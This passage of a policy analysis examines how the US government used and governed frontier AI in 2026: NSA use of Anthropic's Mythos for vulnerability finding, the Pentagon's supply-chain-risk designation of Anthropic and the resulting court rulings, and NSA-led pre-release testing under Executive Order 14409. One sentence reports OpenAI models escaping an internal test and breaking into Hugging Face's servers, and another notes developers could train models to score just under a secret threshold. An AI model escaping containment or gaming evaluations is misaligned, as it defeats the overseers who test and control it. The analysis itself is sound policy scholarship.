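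The narrower account is more believable, because it describes what a security test normally produces and Warner was repeating a conversation. But officials have reason to play down flaws in secret networks, and the NSA declined to comment. Neither account includes the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the point from which the testers began. The starting point matters because classified networks are designed never to connect to the public internet, so the testers presumably gave the model a way in that a foreign hacker would first have had to find. CSIS nonetheless repeats Warner's version, writing that Mythos could "reportedly" breach the most sensitive classified systems in hours.

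### Exploit or repair

The NSA can simply fix a flaw in its own network, but when it finds one in a product that people also use in Beijing and Tehran, it faces a long-standing choice between keeping the flaw secret for spying and reporting it for repair. The US government has an interagency procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

A secret flaw keeps its value only while nobody else finds it. Suppose that in any month there is a probability *p* that someone else does. Then

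chance that the flaw is still secret after *n* months = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, the flaw has a 78% chance of lasting a year. If *p* is 20%, the chance falls to 7%. These values are only illustrations, but models that search code cheaply must raise the real one. A spy agency that hoards flaws will then lose them sooner, and in the meantime American systems are exposed to more people who have found the same flaws. The agency also loses less by reporting a flaw if its model can soon find another. Both effects favour repair, at least until flaws become scarce, as they seem to have in curl.

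Publishing a fix can be dangerous because it shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it. A model that is very good at writing exploits gives those users less time. Rosen and Covino argue that limiting access to a model helps defenders only if agencies share what they learn quickly enough for others to patch their systems. The start was not promising, because the NSA, which can exploit unrepaired flaws, had Mythos Preview before CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency whose main concern is getting flaws repaired. CISA did not have the model in April, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was reportedly trying out the model.

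The NSA also no longer decides whether a flaw gets fixed. In the 1970s it could at least bargain with IBM before IBM's cipher became public. Now Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain the software, and its partners repair their own products, without having to ask whether American intelligence is relying on those flaws. Project Glasswing may therefore have closed some of the NSA's routes into foreign networks, along with some of China's routes into American ones.

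### Losing Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the Preview, to a limited group of users. Three days later the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5.

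Defense One attributes the NSA's loss of access to Mythos 5 to the export controls, and the timing supports this. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, suggests that the Pentagon's designation of the company was responsible, but the NSA had used Mythos for about two months while the designation was in force. It lost the new model a week after the export order. That order was aimed at foreigners and the NSA employs only US citizens, so the agency seems to have lost access as a side effect of the general shutdown.

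The loss was partial. One source told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos at all, according to the account that *The Economist*'s editor passed on, because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. These included government agencies, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) does not say whether the NSA was one of them. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July.

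The NSA could not easily have built a replacement. It was short of chips, and almost all the relevant experts work in the private sector, as CSIS observes. The agency also may not know how far the product it uses lags behind the developer's best model. Rosen and Covino note that developers usually run their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, and that existing testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for release. Even a copy of the weights would give the agency only a partial understanding of the model, because nobody can yet work out from the weights everything a model will do.

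A week before the shutdown, President Trump had signed NSPM-11, which called for contract clauses to stop suppliers from switching off government systems. Such a clause protects agencies from a supplier that chooses to cut them off, but it did not help when the supplier was obeying another part of the same government. A contract with a second developer would have been more useful, and intelligence officials already hoped the Anthropic deal would lead to one with OpenAI.

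## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides how a model may be used

While the NSA was using Mythos, its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to remove Anthropic's products from every military system. The Pentagon objected to two limits in Anthropic's terms, not to the models' performance. The limits barred military customers from using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare (letting a weapon choose and attack targets without a human decision) or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic would not drop the limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk.

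### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got special versions, called Claude Gov, in March 2025. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

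Anthropic's terms for these customers were looser than its commercial ones. The customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even to attack foreign computers, but the terms always included the two bans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it relied on the department to comply with them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked for permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, describes the company as demanding assurances and the government as rejecting any restrictions. That is accurate, but the department was already using Claude under terms that included those assurances.

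Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, a claim that tests could support or refute. His argument about surveillance, which no test of Claude could settle, was that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

Two incidents made the talks harder. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Then, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)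 quotes Michael as writing that an executive's questions about an operation abroad had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use in question.

### From ultimatum to designation

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract the department signed. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard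 to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implied that it was essential to the military.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred companies that supply the military from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

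The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei, and on 4 March he wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department relied on two laws with similar but not identical definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713 of Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
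| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the designation forbids | Anthropic's supplying products or services for national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Department contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it to do work for the department |
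| Result in court | A California district court set it aside on 27 August 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The section 3252 designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In court, government lawyers said the designation left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the department. Contractors could also use it to write software for military systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

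Customers reacted to the post long before the lawyers explained the law. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went directly to the appeals court in Washington, as Congress requires for challenges under the 2018 law. The other went to Judge Lin in California, who suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August.

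Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

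The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The California district court treated this as direct evidence of the motive. Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's two bans had been in force for two years while the department praised the company and cleared it for classified work, and nobody had called it a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

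She also found little support for the security claim. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. It stopped defending Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The judge answered that the department tests each version before using it.

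That answer is weaker than it sounds, because tests can't reveal everything a model will do. But the limits of testing apply to every developer's models, so they are a poor reason to single out one company. The government's own behaviour hurt its case more. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to try to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or to discuss working with the company on Mythos, as the White House did in April.

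Judge Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting, and that the company did not fit section 3252's definition. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals ruling

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

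In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted that Anthropic admits training restrictions into its models and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that the company meant well but read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also considered it irrelevant that Anthropic had no way to turn Claude off remotely, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one. On this reading, a developer's ordinary influence over its own model is enough to create a security risk.

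The record of refusals only weakly supports that conclusion. In one 2025 incident that the government cited repeatedly, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

The majority also rejected the speech claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Amodei had argued for limits on AI for years while the department kept awarding Anthropic work, and talks continued after he published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January. The department acted only when Anthropic refused its contract term.

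Both courts therefore relied on the same sequence of events. That sequence can't settle the question, because Anthropic had kept good relations with the government for years while both advocating publicly and limiting how its models were used, and on 26 February Amodei refused the term and criticised it publicly in the same statement. The breadth of the response is better evidence. The refused contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using it too. That government-wide order was at issue only in Judge Lin's case, which is part of the reason both rulings can stand. The appeals judges also said they had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law.

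At the hearing in May, Judge Henderson, the dissenter, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the speech claim.

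The words "any person" support the majority's reading, since section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and the 2018 law does not. But every developer trains its models to behave in certain ways and changes them with each version. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers every AI company, and only the secretary's discretion determines which suppliers are treated as threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of more uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates suggests that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

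On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also disputes the finding that the lack of advance notice did no harm. The panel had reasoned that Anthropic had a chance to respond after the exclusion and failed to change the secretary's mind. Anthropic objects that this leaves an American company with less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November,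 so the designation remained in force.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". His view should carry less weight because he was criticising a rival that had just won the business.

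If the safety layer is software that blocks certain requests, it would change what the model does for military users. Anthropic's bans changed nothing in the model and worked only if officials obeyed them. By the appeals court majority's test, the software looks more like manipulation than the bans do, which is awkward for the court's reasoning. The practical difference is that the Pentagon had agreed to the software but not to the bans.

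The government's position also varied between agencies. The NSA's draft contract with Anthropic showed that the intelligence agencies could accept terms close to the ones that had led the rest of the Defense Department to exclude the company.

### The Pentagon's demand becomes general policy

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, extended part of the Pentagon's position to national security agencies in general. Section 2(c) bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or altering models without approval, and section 3(b) covers ending contracts with repeat offenders.

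Section 2(c) addresses the fear in Michael's memorandum that a supplier might switch off its product during a war. On the facts in the California case, Anthropic already met the section's requirement for the models it had installed. It is harder to judge whether new versions would comply. If a developer retrains a model and it then refuses more requests, an agency could say that the company has degraded it, although the agency could also keep the old version. Section 2(c) by itself would not forbid a written promise not to use a model for mass surveillance, because such a promise neither disables nor alters anything.

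Section 3(b) is milder than what happened to Anthropic. It applies to repeated conduct, and the penalty is the loss of government contracts. A buyer may reasonably insist on products that keep working, and may stop dealing with suppliers that won't provide them. It doesn't need to label those suppliers as threats or frighten away their other customers.

### Who should decide

The argument for the government begins with accountability. The military answers to elected officials, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do. Michael's story about calling Anthropic for permission best illustrates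 the problem, since an officer can't plan an operation that depends on whether someone at the company answers the phone.

Hegseth overstated the case when he called this a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department had accepted the limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A refusal works as a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. If other models are as good, the military loses little when Anthropic refuses. If they aren't, the government has a real problem, but banning the best model makes it worse.

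The argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows how its product fails and need not take part in everything the law has yet to forbid. This matters most where a model makes practical something lawmakers never expected anyone to do, such as analyzing commercially bought data in bulk. Data brokers sell location histories gathered from phone apps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not address data that an agency buys.

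Suppose an agency buys a month of location data on 100 million Americans, and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out where one person sleeps, works and worships. Then

100 million people × 10 minutes ≈ 16.7 million hours ≈ 8,300 analysts working for a year

No agency would spend that much labour on people it doesn't suspect of anything. If a model can do the same work for one cent a person, the whole job costs $1 million, and most people lose the protection that the higher cost gave them, even though the legality of the purchase hasn't changed. The figures are invented, but they show how privacy can depend on the cost of labour as much as on law.

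The Pentagon's assurances may not help here. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. But if the department's lawyers conclude that analysing purchased data is lawful, they may also conclude that it isn't mass surveillance. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves both judgments to them. The appeal to democracy is least convincing in this case, because Congress may never have voted on the practice, and the people whose data is analysed are unlikely to learn enough to sue.

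Anthropic's ban would be an imperfect protection too. The company could not tell whether officials were breaking it, and officials could take the data to another developer's model. Nobody elected Amodei to decide where analysis ends and mass surveillance begins. A refusal can make that question public, as this one did, and give Congress a reason to answer it. A developer is entitled to refuse, but the country can't rely on developers' contracts instead of a surveillance law.

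The government has a stronger case on autonomous weapons. The military can test whether Claude is reliable enough, and it is responsible for the result. A developer that doubts its product's reliability can decline to sell it for that purpose, as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for aircraft. The two sides may also have disagreed less than they seemed to, since Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

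### Capability, politics or procurement

The dispute began over terms of purchase. Weeks before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, Hegseth demanded the same "any lawful use" wording from every AI supplier, as a large buyer would. Capability mattered mainly because Claude was useful enough for the Pentagon to want it without restrictions. It did not trigger the designation, which came five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

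Politics best explains the severity of the government's response. The government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than comparable models, yet it treated only Anthropic this way. The other suppliers had apparently accepted the Pentagon's terms, however, so they differed from Anthropic in more than their relations with the White House. A better comparison would be a developer that the administration favours and that refused the same clause. But procurement concerns can't easily explain the attacks on Anthropic's ideology or a ban that extended to agencies with no part in defence.

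The capability of Anthropic's models then limited how far the punishment went. Within weeks of the President's order, officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic and the NSA was using it.

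## Executive Order 14409: the NSA decides which models need scrutiny

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about models the military already used. The government also wanted to examine models before their release, and until June 2026 a civilian office did most of that work.

### Testing before the order

In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of results or include every frontier developer. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI signed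 similar agreements with those three companies on 5 May 2026.

Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a model refuses every request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who stole it and trained it to stop refusing.

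Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails. The agreements seemed to mean a larger role for CAISI. But four weeks later, President Trump gave the central role to the NSA. His order does not mention CAISI and lists CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only among the offices to consult. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) quotes a White House spokeswoman calling the President's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

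Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* summarises its story. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, pointing out that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

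Claude Mythos helps to explain why an administration that disliked regulation wanted tests at all. Rivalry within the government is a better explanation for why the NSA took the lead from an office that already had agreements with five developers. But the order's focus on hacking also gave officials a technical reason to choose the NSA.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Benchmarking means scoring models on a set of tasks to compare them. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

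The order is less clear about who applies the threshold than most accounts suggest. After the clause on setting the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and several other officials. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include the decision on each model, which is also the usual reading and would mean that the director both sets the threshold and applies it. Section 3(b) leaves some doubt, because it invites developers to "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a model qualifies, without naming an office.

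Section 3(b) also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models. The government and developers would together select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the models early so that these partners could strengthen their defences.

The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Several summaries describe this as 30 days before public release, which is wrong. The sequence is

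government (up to 30 days) → trusted partners (no set period) → the public

Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gives the government one week complies. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, since the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his adviser David Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases. That is plausible if developers run their own final checks during those 30 days. But a 90-day review could have used up a model's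 entire lead, since Mahmood estimates that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in about three months.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not rule out blocking a release, however, because section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

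The word "mandatory" also leaves room for pressure. In CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a line-by-line commentary on the order, Caleb Withers writes that developers will be mindful of the government's other "carrots and sticks", partly because of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

### An imaginary model

Suppose a company called Larch is finishing a model called Heron and plans to sell access to it online. Heron writes excellent code, so Larch suspects it is also good at hacking.

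Larch first has to guess whether Heron will qualify as a covered model, because the threshold is classified and the order contains no other definition. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it describes a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Larch also can't tell whether the threshold will change. James Sanders of CNAS explains that a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as more developers reached it, while a rising one would cover only the most advanced.

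If Larch approaches the government, officials will presumably need to test Heron. But section 3(b) provides access only to models already "covered", and no public rule explains what Larch must supply for the initial test. If Larch doesn't approach the government, the NSA can still run its benchmark once Heron is on sale. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the order attaches no duty to the label, so the label would hurt Larch only if customers, investors or other agencies treated it as a warning.

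The NSA finds that Heron qualifies. The government shares its assessments "as appropriate", so Larch may never see the score. If Larch disputes the result, the order offers no way to settle the disagreement, as Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out.

The 30 days now begin. According to Axios, Heron would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and their use would be logged. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The precautions are sensible, because a government copy gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

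No published rule covers what happens if the testers find Heron too dangerous. They can advise Larch to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to make it wait. It is also unclear what the NSA may do with a model that finds unknown software flaws. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on use without listing any. The order also created a clearinghouse for repairing flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, but does not require the NSA to report flaws it finds using Heron.

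Larch and the government then choose the trusted partners. The government has published no criteria for this choice, which matters commercially because a bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. According to Axios, it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, three of America's closest intelligence allies, got access to Mythos only in the week of the order, according to CNAS. After the partners have had early access, Larch decides when to release Heron to everyone else.

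Larch could avoid the process by publishing Heron's weights, because the framework excludes open-weight models, or by keeping Heron for its own research. Sanders notes that the review applies only to models that developers plan to release, which might encourage them to keep more models in-house. Models kept in-house can also do harm. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release could easily come too late to prevent such an incident.

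The threshold covers only hacking, so Heron's other abilities don't count. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review.

### The framework and its secrecy

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details. Officials presented it to companies the next day. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also commented on a draft. The White House does not intend to publish the framework.

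| Part of the system | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified; officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| Framework, including procedures and terms | Unclassified, but only selected companies have seen it |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Not public |
| List of trusted partners | Not public |

The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports two defences of the secrecy, national security and the evolving nature of the document. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which attacks the NSA considers feasible. Publishing the procedure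 carries neither risk. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The document's evolving nature is an even weaker defence, since agencies routinely publish documents and revise them later.

Secrecy could also undermine the programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry firms outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. Many of these firms have less advanced models and probably wouldn't qualify anyway, but some may catch up. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

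Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that several rounds of models could pass through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The group also calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory regime", a charge that depends largely on how the Commerce Department used its export powers in June.

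On the day of the company briefing, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that conventional regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Exempting open-weight models suits the aim of spreading them, but it weakens the testing. Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model if someone later discovers a danger. The exemption does less harm while open-weight models remain behind the frontier, and officials told companies that they might end it.

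It is also unclear how much testing the programme has produced. When Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", he did not name the participants or disclose whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational. The access he described goes beyond the order, which provides early access only to models above the threshold. It is closer to what a customer would want, and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, encourages agencies to buy from many suppliers.

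### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

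The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability", a wider range of dangers than the NSA's benchmark covers. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards).

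The leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what they could do if a company did either. They discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to the White House. The accord that AI executives signed in September is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

### An intelligence agency or a civilian office

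The argument for the NSA rests on what its staff know. Horizon considers the NSA's cyber talent among the deepest in government. Its staff have clearances and see secret intelligence on how foreign hackers work and which systems they attack. A test based on that knowledge could measure whether a model would help a real adversary against a real target. Testers without it have to rely more on public exercises, whose solutions a model may have seen in training. But the NSA can share much of this advantage. Commerce Department staff can hold clearances too, and the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly already works with CAISI on evaluations.

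Civilian testers also normally keep their test questions secret. But according to Sanders, classifying the whole process is unusual, because evaluators routinely publish their methods and results. Publication lets other researchers find mistakes, and it lets companies and foreign governments judge a model without relying on the NSA's word.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Defense One relays a *New York Times* report that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may want a low threshold, to get early access to more models, and may want powerful models to stay in few hands for longer. These interests do not prove misconduct, but outsiders could not tell if they had influenced a decision, because the threshold and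 results are classified.

Suspicion alone could hurt sales of American AI abroad. Daniel Remler of CNAS fears that putting an intelligence agency in charge will send the wrong message to allies who might buy it. A foreign bank could reasonably wonder what the NSA did with a model during its 30 days. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* raises a related concern about the government's privileged access to systems trained on huge amounts of personal data. That concern is less persuasive, because access to a model doesn't give the government its training data, and the public can usually use the same model soon afterwards.

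A civilian office would have no spying mission, and Britain already has one doing this work. But civilian control doesn't guarantee openness. CAISI's first agreements included no public reporting, and the White House stopped its later reports just by issuing an instruction. Only a law requiring publication would prevent the White House from doing that again.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in the same week as the order, proposed making CAISI the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this preference for civilian scientists with the NSA's role under the order. OpenAI also wanted national rules modelled on laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier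 AI* calls "reverse federalism".

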